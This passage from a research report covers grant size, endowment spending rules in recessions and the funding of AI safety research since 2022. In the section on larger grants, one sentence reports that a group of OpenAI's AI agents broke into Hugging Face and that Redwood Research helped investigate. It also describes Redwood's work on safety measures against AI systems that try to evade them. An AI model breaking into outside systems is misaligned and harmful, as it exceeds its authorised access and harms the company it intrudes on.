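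NSERC benefits from its connection with Hinton, but he was not a typical recipient. In 2005 he received C$121,000 a year, more than four times the average for new researchers ten years later. His career shows that the scheme funded a famous scientist's work on neural networks, but it is weaker evidence of how unknown researchers fared.

According to the University of Guelph, NSERC now awards up to three prizes a year in Hinton's name, worth C$100,000 each, to Discovery Grant applicants who make creative use of AI in other sciences. These prizes reward people for using a popular technique, whereas Hinton was working on an unpopular one in 1987.

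### Does a larger grant buy more science?

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, used Discovery Grants to test whether concentrating money on fewer people pays off. They took 374 researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution who had won grants in 2002, and added up each one's funding over four years. They then counted the papers each person published from 2003 to 2006 and the citations those papers had received by 2012. They fitted the results to

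I = aFᵇ

where *I* is a researcher's impact, *F* is funding and *a* is a constant. The exponent *b* is what matters for policy. If it is 1, doubling a grant doubles the impact, and it makes no difference how a council divides its money. If it is below 1, two ordinary grants achieve more than one double-sized grant.

In animal biology, *b* was 0.40 for the number of papers, and it was nearly the same in ecology. Since 2⁰·⁴⁰ is about 1.3, one researcher with a double grant would publish about 1.3 times as many papers as one with an ordinary grant, while two researchers with ordinary grants would together publish twice as many. In chemistry *b* was 0.84, which was not clearly different from 1.

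Fortin and Currie also compared the best single paper from each arrangement, because a funder may care more about one great discovery than about the total. The best paper by a researcher with double funding could be expected to receive 58 per cent more citations than the best paper by one colleague with ordinary funding. But researchers with the same funding differed greatly, and a council that funds two people gets the better of two attempts. On average, the best paper by the researcher with double funding received 14 per cent fewer citations than the best paper from a random pair with ordinary funding. Two small grants also produced 20 per cent more very highly cited papers than one large grant.

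The case is less one-sided than their summary suggests. For total citations, the estimates of *b* ran from 0.73 to 1.14, and they could not rule out a value of 1 in any of the three fields. Their argument for small grants therefore rests on the number of papers and on the most cited ones. Reviewers gave more money to people with stronger records, who would probably have published more anyway, and this would make large grants look better than they are. On the other side, some research costs more per paper.

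Researchers whose grants rose between the first four-year period and the next did not, on average, have more impact afterwards. This finding bears most directly on picking winners, because if a panel could tell who was about to do well, we would expect some sign of it in these researchers' later impact.

The study's measure limits what it can show about out-of-favour ideas. A paper from 2003–2006 had six to nine years to collect citations, and the 1997 paper on LSTM would have failed that test. The sample also contains only people who had won a grant, and all the grants were small, so Fortin and Currie have no results on researchers whom the panel turned down or on grants of several million dollars.

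### The wider evidence on size

Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely. Nineteen of the 92 measured how the size of research grants relates to scientific performance. In 17 of these, larger grants had no visible effect, a negative one, or a benefit that levelled off or shrank above some threshold. In the other two, impact rose with funding, but neither study included a test for a threshold.

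The thresholds are far above the size of a Discovery Grant. Across 2,938 American grants for basic medical science, a laboratory's output rose only modestly once its funding passed about $250,000–300,000, and fell above about $750,000. Several of the studies favour teams of roughly five to eight people, and C$31,000 a year does not pay for a team of five. Aagaard and colleagues therefore concluded that grants can be too small as well as too large, so their review is weak support for grants of $50,000.

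Two of the studies they reviewed are closer to this history. One compared South African professors who held well-funded research chairs with similar professors who did not, and estimated that each extra publication from a chairholder cost 22 times the usual amount. Alberta's chair for Sutton was a similar arrangement, although Alberta wanted people and companies as well as papers. The other study followed twelve Scandinavian "centres of excellence" and concluded that the grants added more to less recognised groups than to those that were already famous. This is encouraging for a funder of neglected research, where the same sum may go further, but twelve centres is a small sample.

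Aagaard and colleagues acknowledge most of the review's weaknesses. Nearly half of the 92 papers concern medical science, and more than half concern North America. Of the 24 papers with data on funding and performance, ten relied on simple correlations. Most measured performance in papers and citations, which tend to undervalue novel work. Aagaard and colleagues therefore think the benefits of spreading money are larger than measured. They may be right, but the same bias could equally hide the benefits of a large grant that lets somebody work on a strange idea for ten years.

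### Long appointments with room to fail

How long a grant lasts is a separate choice from how large it is. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied grant length in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011) by comparing two ways of paying American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a wealthy medical charity, appoints scientists rather than funding their projects. It pays them for five years at a time, is lenient at the first review, and winds the money down gradually if it does not renew. The other way, and the ordinary one, is a fixed-term NIH grant.

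A study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed in the mid-1990s with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, weighting the second group so that its earlier record matched that of the first. After their appointments, the HHMI scientists published about 40 per cent more papers than the comparison group, and nearly twice as many in the most-cited 1 per cent. They also had about a third more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had written before, and the subjects of their papers changed more. This pattern is what one would expect from people who were taking more risks.

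The HHMI study is the best evidence that patient funding changes what scientists do, but it doesn't isolate the effect of patience. HHMI appointments bring more money and prestige as well as more time, and any of the three could have raised the number of hits. HHMI also picks people near the top of their profession. The study therefore supports giving someone like Hinton or Sutton a long appointment, but it is little help in deciding whether to fund a young researcher in an out-of-favour subject, whom HHMI would never pick.

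European results point the same way. Veugelers and colleagues studied the European Research Council (ERC), which gives large grants for about five years, and found in 2022 that its panels penalised high-risk proposals. According to the summary in *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), early-career researchers who won a grant were then more likely to take risks than unsuccessful applicants, but advanced researchers showed no such effect. So a large grant can free a young scientist to try something unusual, provided that a fairly safe proposal gets them past the panel.

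### Can large funders spot what will grow?

A funder that concentrates its money has to be good at choosing. In *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, Gracia (2026) tested how well eight European and American research funders chose topics, using the twenty biomedical topics named in the most grants from each. A topic passed if its yearly number of publications tripled within three years and reached at least 100. Between 20.8 and 35.8 per cent of the funders' topics passed, compared with 22.3 per cent of topics drawn at random from a list of candidates.

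Gracia runs a company with its own method of detecting topics, which scored 70.8 per cent. He has not published how it works. The comparison also seems unfair to the funders, because the topics that appear in the most grants are usually large already, and large topics seldom triple in size. He matched topics by exact name, which may miss grants that describe the same work in other words. The result is a reason to doubt that big funders can predict growth three years ahead, but little more. Neural networks would have failed his test in 2004, since their publications did not grow rapidly until after 2012.

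Large funders also tend to choose the same things. Madsen and Aagaard (2020), in *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, found that Danish funding went overwhelmingly to a small elite of researchers and a narrow set of topics. They think this was probably unplanned, and happened because public and private funders had overlapping priorities, used similar criteria of excellence and did not coordinate. If five foundations give large grants on the same criteria, a researcher rejected by one will probably be rejected by the rest. The six funders in the table helped out-of-favour researchers partly because their criteria differed so much.

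*Improving disruptive research in the EU* (2026) argues against concentrating research in a few highly competitive institutions, which it considers unlikely to deliver disruptive research for a whole country. It compares research on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, in Singapore and in the ERC's programme. The two produced similar numbers of papers, but Singapore had 11 with 126 to 199 citations and 6 with 200 to 315, while the ERC had 4 and 1. However, graphene was one of the most fashionable subjects in physics, so the comparison is about success in a crowded field rather than keeping an unpopular subject alive.

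Even Canada seems to be moving away from spreading its money across many grants. Parhizkari and Ghiasi (2026), in *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects*, found that NSERC's total funding rose between 2001 and 2024 while the number of grants fell, especially after 2017. Subjects such as theoretical physics and organic chemistry lost ground to applied ones. The paper scores each subject by comparing its average funding and number of grants in the later half of the period with those in the earlier half, so a negative score means decline. Theoretical physics and chemistry scored −0.88 for training awards, which fund students, but only −0.01 for Discovery Grants, the base grants. The base grants protected an unfashionable subject much better than the training awards did. These are only two of many scores, but a subject that loses its students will be in trouble a generation later,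 even if its professors keep their grants.

### The case for each

Small grants are attractive because nobody has to know which idea will succeed. Fortin and Currie compare each grantee to an experiment, and diversity among researchers to genetic diversity, which helps a species when its environment changes unpredictably. With a success rate of 63 per cent, reviewers also need only decide that the applicant is competent, whatever they think of the subject, whereas a panel that funds one proposal in ten has to find reasons to reject good ones, and an unpopular subject is an easy reason.

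Small grants may also reduce the cost of reviewing applications. Richard Gordon and Bryan Poulin calculated that reviewing NSERC's applications cost more than giving every qualified researcher a baseline grant would, though others have disputed this. But a council that divides the same budget into many small awards has more applications to process, and American officials heard this complaint when they tried to limit how much money one laboratory could hold.

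Some research needs large grants because it cannot be done in small pieces. A team needs several salaries at once, and computers are large single purchases. The computers that public bodies bought for Hinton in 2002 would have taken four years of his NSERC money. A large grant also gives a group enough people to compete with richer laboratories, which Rosenblatt's group could not do.

Base funding goes only to people who already have jobs, which is another limitation and one that is easy to miss in a study of professors. When a subject is out of favour, departments stop hiring in it, and a student who cannot get a post never becomes eligible for a base grant. A C$30,000 grant would have been useless to Sutton in 2003 because he had no salary, whereas Alberta's offer included one.

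### Ten million dollars, divided two ways

Suppose a foundation with $10 million to spend this year can make either 200 grants of $50,000 or five of $2 million, a size that is not unusual for the larger grants in AI safety. Of its 320 applicants, four work on one particular minority line of research. Making 200 grants would fund 62.5 per cent of applicants, about the same share as in Canada, while making five would fund 1.6 per cent.

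If every applicant has the same chance, the probability that at least one of the four gets a small grant is

1 − (1 − 0.625)⁴ ≈ 0.98

and the same calculation for the large grants gives 0.06. The table adds two less favourable cases.

| | 200 grants of $50,000 | 5 grants of $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Four researchers, same chance as everyone else | 98% | 6% |
| Four researchers, half the usual chance | 78% | 3% |
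| Only one researcher on the line | 63% | 2% |

The minority line gets the same average funding under either scheme, $125,000 in the first row. Small grants nearly always give it close to that amount, while large grants usually give it nothing and occasionally give it $2 million.

Real panels rank people instead of drawing lots, which can widen the gap between the two schemes. If the panel ranks all four researchers between 100th and 200th, all of them get money under the small-grant scheme and none do under the large-grant scheme. If it ranks them below 200th, they get nothing under either. Spreading the money therefore protects a line of research that experts consider mediocre, but not one they consider worthless.

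A contrarian foundation could ignore the ranking and reserve all five large grants for neglected lines. But if there are twenty such lines and it cannot tell which will succeed, each has a 25 per cent chance of being funded, which is much better than 6 per cent but still far below 98 per cent.

Whether 98 per cent is worth having depends on what $50,000 can pay for. For a professor who already has a salary and whose research is cheap, it pays most of the cost of a student and keeps the work going. Backpropagation and LSTM needed little more than that. For a researcher who needs a team of five at $100,000 each a year, it covers about five weeks, while $2 million covers four years.

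The foundation could combine the two schemes. If it makes two grants of $2 million and 120 of $50,000, the chance that at least one of the four gets a small grant falls only from 98 to 85 per cent. For a line with a single researcher, the chance falls from 63 to 38 per cent. The foundation could also reserve the two large grants for people who have kept an unpopular subject going on small grants for several years, roughly as CIFAR did in 2004.

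## How foundation endowments and grants behave in recessions

A fall in the stock market shrinks a foundation's endowment. How soon this affects grantees depends on the law, on the foundation's *spending rule* (the formula that calculates each year's spending from the value of the assets), and on whether the trustees follow the rule.

### The US minimum

Each year, a private foundation in the United States must spend on charitable purposes about 5 per cent of the average market value of the assets it does not use directly in its charitable work. The U.S. Code sets the amount at 5 per cent, less certain taxes. The Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout* gives the example of a foundation with average assets of $1 million, which must spend $48,250, or 4.825 per cent, after the adjustments. Both grants and the cost of awarding them count towards the required amount.

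The foundation has until the end of the following year to pay out the minimum. According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a foundation that misses the deadline owes a tax of 30 per cent on the shortfall for each year it remains unpaid, and a further 100 per cent if it has not made up the money within 90 days of a notice. A foundation that spends more than the minimum can subtract the excess from its minimum in the next five years.

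This is only a minimum, and it gives trustees little help in planning. It falls with the endowment, so a foundation that always paid exactly the minimum would cut its grants by 30 per cent within a year of a 30 per cent loss. It also does not cap spending. The Foundation Center's *New Reports Shed Light on Payout Practices and Expense Patterns* found that 46 per cent of endowed foundations had an average payout rate (the share of the endowment spent in a year) of 5 to 5.9 per cent between 2007 and 2009, while nearly one in five paid out 10 per cent or more. The very largest foundations tended to stay close to the minimum.

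### Three spending rules

Let E(t) be the value of the endowment when the trustees set the budget for year t, and S(t) the amount they spend. The simplest rule takes 5 per cent of the current value:

S(t) = 0.05 × E(t)

A second takes 5 per cent of the average over three years:

S(t) = 0.05 × [E(t) + E(t−1) + E(t−2)] / 3

The third, the 80/20 rule, starts from last year's spending and moves it a fifth of the way towards 5 per cent of the current value:

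S(t) = 0.8 × S(t−1) + 0.2 × 0.05 × E(t)

Suppose an endowment has been worth 100 for years, so that all three rules give 5, and then falls to 70 and stays there.

| Spending | Current value | Three-year average | 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| First year | 3.50 | 4.50 | 4.70 |
| Second year | 3.50 | 4.00 | 4.46 |
| Third year | 3.50 | 3.50 | 4.27 |
| Three years together | 10.50 | 12.00 | 13.43 |

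Averaging delays the full cut until the third year. The 80/20 rule delays it much longer, with spending still at 3.66 after ten years and falling towards 3.5. The delay helps a researcher in the middle of a three-year grant a good deal, but it helps one who needs ten years of support much less.

The delay also leaves a smaller endowment, though the table holds it at 70 whatever the foundation spends. If the investments earned 5 per cent a year, the 80/20 rule would pay out more than they earned, and the endowment would fall to about 67 after three years.

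Averaging fits US law fairly well because a foundation can use excess payments from a downturn to cover shortfalls in the recovery. In the example, a foundation using the three-year rule pays a total of 1.5 more than the minimum in the first two years, ignoring the small adjustments. If the endowment then jumps back to 100 in the fourth year, the foundation pays only 4 and 4.5 in the next two years, when the minimum is 5. The carried-forward excess exactly covers this shortfall of 1.5. A foundation that had started averaging during a boom would have no excess to use and would have to pay more than its rule required.

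### The recessions of 2001 and 2008

The Foundation Center, which became part of the research organisation Candid in 2019, has tracked US foundations since 1975. The figures in this table come from Lawrence and Mukai's *Foundation Growth and Giving Estimates* (2010), except the 2009 giving figure, which is a later revision.

| Year | Total assets, $ billion | Total giving, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
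| 2000 | 486.1 | 27.6 |
| 2001 | 467.3 | 30.5 |
| 2002 | 435.2 | 30.4 |
| 2003 | 476.7 | 30.3 |
| 2007 | 682.2 | 44.4 |
| 2008 | 565.0 | 46.8 |
| 2009 | 583.4 (estimate) | about 46 (first estimate 42.9) |

Between 2000 and 2002 foundations lost a tenth of their assets, yet their giving rose by a tenth because they were still catching up with the boom of the late 1990s. Giving then stayed almost flat for two years, a fall of about 4 per cent after inflation. In the earlier recessions of 1981–82 and 1990–91, giving rose slightly after inflation, according to Grantmakers In Health's *Foundations and the Economic Downturn* (2009).

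The crash of 2008 was harder on foundations. The main share indices fell by 34 to 47 per cent that year, according to Grantmakers in the Arts' *The Outlook for Foundation Giving*, and foundations' total assets fell by 17 per cent. The total fell less than the assets of many large foundations, partly because it includes new gifts. In a survey by the Chronicle of Philanthropy, the median loss among 60 large grantmakers was 28 per cent. The Starr Foundation in New York, which held much of its money in shares of the insurer AIG, lost almost 57 per cent. A few foundations that had invested with the fraudster Bernard Madoff closed.

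Lawrence and Mukai first estimated that foundation giving fell by 8.4 per cent in 2009, the largest drop on record. Candid's *Foundations and the Great Recession* later put the drop at 2 per cent, with no further fall in 2010.

Based on the assets in the table, giving would have fallen by 17 per cent in 2009 if every foundation had set its budget from its assets at the end of 2008. If they had all used the average of the last three year-ends, giving would have risen by nearly 1 per cent, because the average for 2006–2008 was slightly higher than the one for 2005–2007. Giving actually fell by 2 per cent, much closer to the result of the averaging rule, although only between a quarter and a third of foundations said they used averages. Some of the others must have raised their payout rates by choice. In a Foundation Center survey in autumn 2009, nearly two in five grantmakers said they had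 drawn on their endowments to support their grants budgets, and more than two-thirds said they had cut their running costs.

The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation did the most to counter the downturn. Although its assets had fallen by about 20 per cent, it raised its planned spending from $3.3 billion to $3.8 billion, about 7 per cent of its assets. Other foundations raised their payout rates but still expected to give less. McGill and Lawrence (2009), in *Grantmakers Describe the Impact of the Economic Crisis on Their Giving*, reported that the Packard Foundation raised its rate from about 6 to 7 per cent and expected its giving to drop by 18 per cent. The Hewlett Foundation expected a drop of 5 to 7 per cent.

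Even when total giving is steady, a particular grantee could lose a lot of funding. The Foundation Center's *Foundation Giving Held Steady in 2010* (2011) reported flat giving that year, but more than 45 per cent of the foundations that answered its survey had reduced theirs. Schlegel's *By the numbers* (2020) counted only grants within the United States and found that they fell by as much as 10.5 per cent and did not return to their 2007 level until 2013. The Gates Foundation spends much of its money abroad, which may explain part of the difference.

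Foundations also tended to protect the grants they had already promised. Ford, Knight and Robert Wood Johnson all said in the crisis that they would honour their existing commitments, and in earlier slumps foundations had spent capital to do so. This helps people who already have multi-year grants but leaves less money for newcomers. If a foundation spends 100 a year and has already promised 60, a 10 per cent cut in its budget reduces new grants by a quarter, from 40 to 30.

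Candid found that foundations' priorities stayed stable, as they had in the 2001 recession. A few funders did say that they were dropping grants outside their main priorities, so a researcher whose subject was one officer's side interest would have been at greater risk of losing funding than the overall pattern suggests.

Living donors were much less steady. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported, using Giving USA's figures, that donations by living Americans fell by 17.5 per cent over 2008 and 2009. An endowment protects a charity better than donations that depend on what individuals feel able to give each year.

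### 2020, 2022 and since

The 2020 recession was short. Share prices fell by about a third in February and March but had regained most of the loss by June. That month, the Ford Foundation and four other foundations announced that they would give more than $1.7 billion on top of their usual grants.

Ford, with an endowment of $13.7 billion, borrowed $1 billion by selling notes that would fall due in 30 and 50 years. The money would raise its payout rate from nearly 6 per cent to about 10 per cent for two years, according to Philanthropy New York's *Ford, Mellon, Doris Duke, Kellogg, and MacArthur Foundations Pledge to Give More*. Doris Duke and Kellogg each planned to raise theirs to about 8 per cent for two years, and Mellon to nearly 8 per cent for one, according to *Inside the Foundation Payout Debate*. MacArthur's increase was probably less than one percentage point. By 2021 eight foundations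 had borrowed a total of about $2.9 billion, on a list in the Chronicle of Philanthropy:

- Ford, $1 billion
- Rockefeller, $700 million
- Mellon, Kellogg and the California Endowment, $300 million each
- MacArthur, $125 million
- Doris Duke and Bush, $100 million each

Ford said it borrowed rather than draw on its endowment because markets were turbulent (Ford Foundation's *FAQs*). Borrowing let it avoid selling investments at a bad price, but committed it to decades of interest payments. At 3 per cent, say, $1 billion costs $30 million a year, about a twentieth of the $550 million in grants Ford had planned for 2020. The foundation gains if its investments earn more than the interest, and otherwise has less money for future grants. Two years after borrowing, it had spent more than 90 per cent of the money. *Foundations’ Debt Strategy Charts New Ground, Raises Policy Questions* (Chronicle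 of Philanthropy, 2020) quoted experts who doubted that many foundations would copy Ford. Borrowing for 50 years at a low rate requires excellent credit, and interest rates rose steeply in 2022.

US shares lost about a fifth of their value in 2022, although there was no official recession. Technology shares, including those behind the fortune of AI safety research's main donor, fell further. Bonds fell too, so a cautious portfolio gave less protection than usual. Foundation giving still held up. Fortune (2026) reports that it has not fallen after inflation in any year since 2010, though the Foundation Center's *Foundation Giving Lost Ground to Inflation in 2011* (2012) estimated a slight fall for 2011. US inflation was about 8 per cent in 2022, so foundations must have given roughly 8 per cent more dollars that year to keep level.

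Averaging probably helped because the years before 2022 had been good. An endowment that grew from 100 to 120 to 140 and then fell by a quarter to 105 would have a three-year average of 121.7, slightly above the previous year's 120. Its trustees could raise grants in a crash by following the averaging rule. The protection is weaker when a second bad year follows or when the boom before the crash was short.

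Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that foundations gave $117.15 billion in 2025, 3 per cent more than in 2024 after inflation, and attributes the growth partly to strong financial markets. In April 2025 JPMorgan had estimated the chance of a recession at 60 per cent, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Recession Ahead?* (2025) reported, but markets ended the year strong. Gifts *to* foundations, which helped to cushion the losses of 2008, fell by 16.2 per cent to $79 billion, although 2024 had been a record year.

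### Universities that cut below their own rules

A spending rule protects grantees only if the trustees keep to it. Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2014), in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, tested whether American universities keep to theirs. Most have a written rule, such as spending 5 per cent of the endowment's average value over three years. The figures here come from the 2010 working paper, as revised in 2012.

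The study followed payouts at about 200 universities that award doctorates from 1993 to 2009, a period with two crashes. To separate endowment losses from the other effects of a recession, it compared universities of the same type, public or private, in the same state and year, whose endowments had performed differently. It also controlled for permanent differences between universities.

When an endowment lost 10 per cent during a year, the university's payout that year was 8.1 per cent lower than expected, or 10.8 per cent lower with the strictest controls. Gains had little effect. The payout rules use past values, so a loss during the year should not have affected that year's payout if the universities had followed their rules.

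Brown and colleagues had enough detail on the written payout rules of 69 universities to calculate what each should have paid. After an endowment loss equal to 10 per cent of a university's annual budget, the payout rate was about half a percentage point below the rate set by the rule, a shortfall of roughly a tenth of the usual 5.2 per cent. The payout rate could still rise in such a year because the endowment had shrunk, but it rose less than the rule required.

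The universities' behaviour fits neither of two respected theories. James Tobin argued that trustees should treat the institution as immortal and spread gains and losses evenly over all generations, which would mean small changes in spending after either. Fischer Black and Robert Merton saw an endowment as insurance that a university should draw on more heavily in bad times, and the universities did nearly the opposite.

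Brown and colleagues call their explanation "endowment hoarding", meaning that a university's leaders may care about the size of the endowment for its own sake, because it brings prestige and perhaps better pay. To test this, they compared each endowment with its value when the current president took office. The extra cuts after losses came entirely from universities whose endowment was within 10 per cent of that starting value, where a further fall would leave the president with less than they inherited. It is hard to see why a merely prudent university would behave this way. But the result rests on only about one observation in eight, and nobody asked the presidents about their motives. A legal limit on spending from gifts that had fallen below their original value did not explain the cuts.

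After an endowment loss equal to 10 per cent of its budget, a university also had 2.9 per cent fewer tenured and tenure-track professors than similar universities in the same year, and lost another 6.1 per cent the next year. Support staff fell by 6.5 per cent, while the number of administrators did not change significantly. These cuts look too large for lower payouts alone to explain. If an endowment is as big as the annual budget, a payout rate half a percentage point below the rule costs the university half a per cent of its budget, far less than the salaries of 9 per cent of its professors. Universities probably also cut jobs because they expected worse years or because donations fell at the same time.

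### Do foundations behave the same way?

Grant-making foundations have similar portfolios and spending rules to universities, and a foundation's president may be just as proud of a large endowment as a university's. The 5 per cent payout law does little to prevent hoarding in a slump, because a foundation that bases its spending on its average assets over several years will usually be above the minimum after a loss and can cut its grants substantially before reaching it.

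Even so, the 2009 totals do not suggest hoarding. Giving fell by about 3 percentage points more than a three-year average would have implied, a small gap beside the 17 per cent loss of assets. In 2010 the average implied a further fall of nearly 2 per cent, but giving did not fall. The Gates Foundation's increase and new gifts to foundations raised the total, so the typical foundation was probably less generous than these figures suggest. Still, Brown and colleagues found that universities broke their rules in the year of the loss itself, whereas foundation giving rose by 5 per cent in 2008.

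One possible reason is that foundations exist to give money away, so a cut is easy to see, whereas a university can spread a cut over many unfilled jobs. Foundations also face public criticism when they hold back. In 2020 people were angry that foundations were "hoarding billions of dollars during a national emergency", in the words of an article that Philanthropy New York carried. Both explanations are guesses, and testing them would mean comparing each foundation's behaviour with its written rules, as Brown and colleagues did for the 69 universities.

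### Raise payouts or guard the endowment?

One argument for raising payouts during recessions is that the same grant does more good in a slump than in a better year. When most funders are cutting, a laboratory that loses its grant has few other places to apply, and students and technicians who leave seldom come back when markets recover.

Keeping spending steady costs the foundation a moderate amount if the slump is short. If the trustees of the endowment that fell from 100 to 70 keep spending 5 a year for three years instead of dropping to 3.5, they spend an extra 4.5, which is 6.4 per cent of what is left. Every later budget will be about 6.4 per cent smaller than it would have been, whether or not the market recovers, but grantees avoid a 30 per cent cut for three years.

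Trustees who want to protect the endowment can reply that nobody knows during a slump how long it will last. If the loss is permanent, a foundation that never cuts its grants will run out of money. At a return of 5 per cent, an endowment of 70 that pays out 5 a year lasts about 25 years, which is a long time for a grantee but a short one for a foundation meant to be permanent. The foundation may also have to sell investments when prices are lowest, so liquidity matters as much as total wealth. Ford entered the 2008 crisis with a highly liquid portfolio and said it could keep making grants without disruption. The Gatsby foundation holds three years of grants in cash and similar assets for the same purpose.

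Patient funders have another reason for restraint, because a subject can stay out of favour for much longer than a recession lasts, as neural networks did until about 2012. Suppose the endowment of a foundation that supported them had fallen from 100 to 70 in the crash of 2001 and then earned 5 per cent a year, while the foundation went on paying out 5 a year. After ten years about 50 would have been left. The foundation could have kept its grants level until the revival, but by then it would have been spending a tenth of its endowment every year, and another loss on the way, like that of 2008, would have left it much less time. If it had held its grants steady for three years and then cut them to 5 per cent of the endowment, it would have kept about 65. Even a foundation that intends to last can therefore afford two or three years of higher payout rates, provided the trustees decide before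 the slump when the extra spending will stop.

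## How AI safety research has been funded since 2022

AI safety research depends mostly on living donors. In the United States, giving by living donors fell much more in 2008 and 2009 than giving by foundations. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It chooses grants mainly for Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In November 2022 the field lost its second-largest funder within days, while Moskovitz's fortune was shrinking. By late 2026 funders were giving roughly ten times as much as in 2022, but much of the new money depended on AI companies' share prices.

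### Who pays

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and bringing them into the field). The organisation expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, about a third of it to AI safety.

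The other private funders are much smaller. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors and runs its own funds, directed over $60 million in 2025. The total on Longview's website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. Macroscopic Ventures planned to donate $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to give $20–40 million. SFF's main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer at Skype who profited from cryptocurrency and led early investments in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, calls him one of Anthropic's largest shareholders.

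If Longview keeps up its pace, these four funders will give about $1.5 billion in 2026. Some of that money may be counted twice, and some may go to other causes, so $1 billion to $1.5 billion is a safer estimate. Coefficient accounts for at least two-thirds of the total.

Governments give much less in grants for AI safety, and some of that money comes from private sources. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which makes grants of £50,000 to £1 million to outside researchers, had a total of over £27 million (about $34 million) in early 2026. OpenAI had contributed $7.5 million of this, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy, the field's main private donor, supplied $5 million. Each contribution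 was more than a fifth of the scheme's total.

### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each dollar. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million that year to several causes. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a post on the movement's online forum, estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects by August.

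Over the whole year, Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million to AI safety and SFF about $7 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, gave about $5 million, about 40 per cent of which came from Open Philanthropy. Counting that money only once, the four funds gave about $115 million, more than a quarter of which came from the Future Fund in half a year.

Its grants included $5 million to Ought, a non-profit building a research assistant called Elicit, and $1.5 million to Lionel Levine of Cornell University for theoretical work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The funder accepted about 4 per cent of applications.

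FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund closed. Grantees lost any instalments still to come. Many who had received money after 11 August also had to return it, because American bankruptcy law makes it easier to reclaim payments made in the 90 days before a filing. A non-profit that had hired somebody in September could owe money it had already spent on wages. The estimate of $32 million leaves out grants made after 1 August, but it may still be too high, because the fund may never have paid some of the earlier ones.

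Open Philanthropy was badly placed to fill the gap. Its money came mainly from Moskovitz's shares in Meta, which lost nearly two-thirds of their value during 2022. In the month FTX failed, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on long-term risks, including risks from AI.

SFF stepped in with about $13 million in its first round of 2023, nearly twice its total for 2022. The recipients included Ought, which had lost its largest new backer, and Redwood Research, FAR.AI and the group that later became METR, all of which still exist. Tallinn came closer than anyone else in this episode to being a counter-cyclical funder, because part of his fortune was in cryptocurrency, which had also crashed in 2022. But the whole round was less than half of what the Future Fund had given in six months.

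### How long the recovery took

Total funding had probably passed its 2022 level by 2024. Coefficient alone committed $168 million that year, although it may define AI safety more broadly than the forum post does. Meta's shares had passed their old peak early in 2024. The worst of the shortage therefore lasted about two years, much less than the roughly seventeen years when neural networks were out of favour for the second time.

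Funding recovered before there were enough grant assessors and strong projects to use it. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of staff to assess grants had held back the programme for a year or two, because suitable people were hard to hire. He also said he was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. In early 2025 the organisation invited proposals for technical research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months, according to Coefficient Giving. Later that year, Coefficient Giving conceded in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it had been slow to act on its view that advances in AI were making technical safety work more valuable, and was "playing catch-up".

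SFF's experience was different. Zvi (2025), who helped choose the fund's grants in three rounds, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021. He found plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025, many of them from organisations that were outgrowing what the fund could support. Some good projects evidently lacked funding while the largest funder had too few people to judge them. If one of Open Philanthropy's few technical grantmakers did not understand a researcher's work, that researcher had little chance of getting a large grant elsewhere.

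### Bigger grants and new organisations

Coefficient Giving now wants to create organisations as well as support existing ones. In September 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". The terms, as quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten, are up to $2 million to develop an idea, up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale, and more for exceptional teams with a strong record.

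Existing grantees have grown too. Coefficient gave Redwood Research $5.3 million in June 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research — General Support (2023)* (2026). Redwood works on safety measures that stay effective even when an AI system tries to get round them. In 2026 OpenAI brought it in to help investigate how a group of OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By then Redwood was running on a $36 million grant, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). The two grants may cover different numbers of years, but Redwood clearly costs much more to run than it did.

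This growth makes the next few years riskier for grantees. An organisation that gets $20 million in late 2026 and spends it over two years will need about $10 million a year in new funding by the end of 2028, and few funders apart from Coefficient could provide it. If Coefficient had to cut its grants, several such organisations would be looking for money at the same time.

### The OpenAI Foundation

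The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could become the largest funder of AI safety research. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. It also said it would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical ways of limiting AI's risks.

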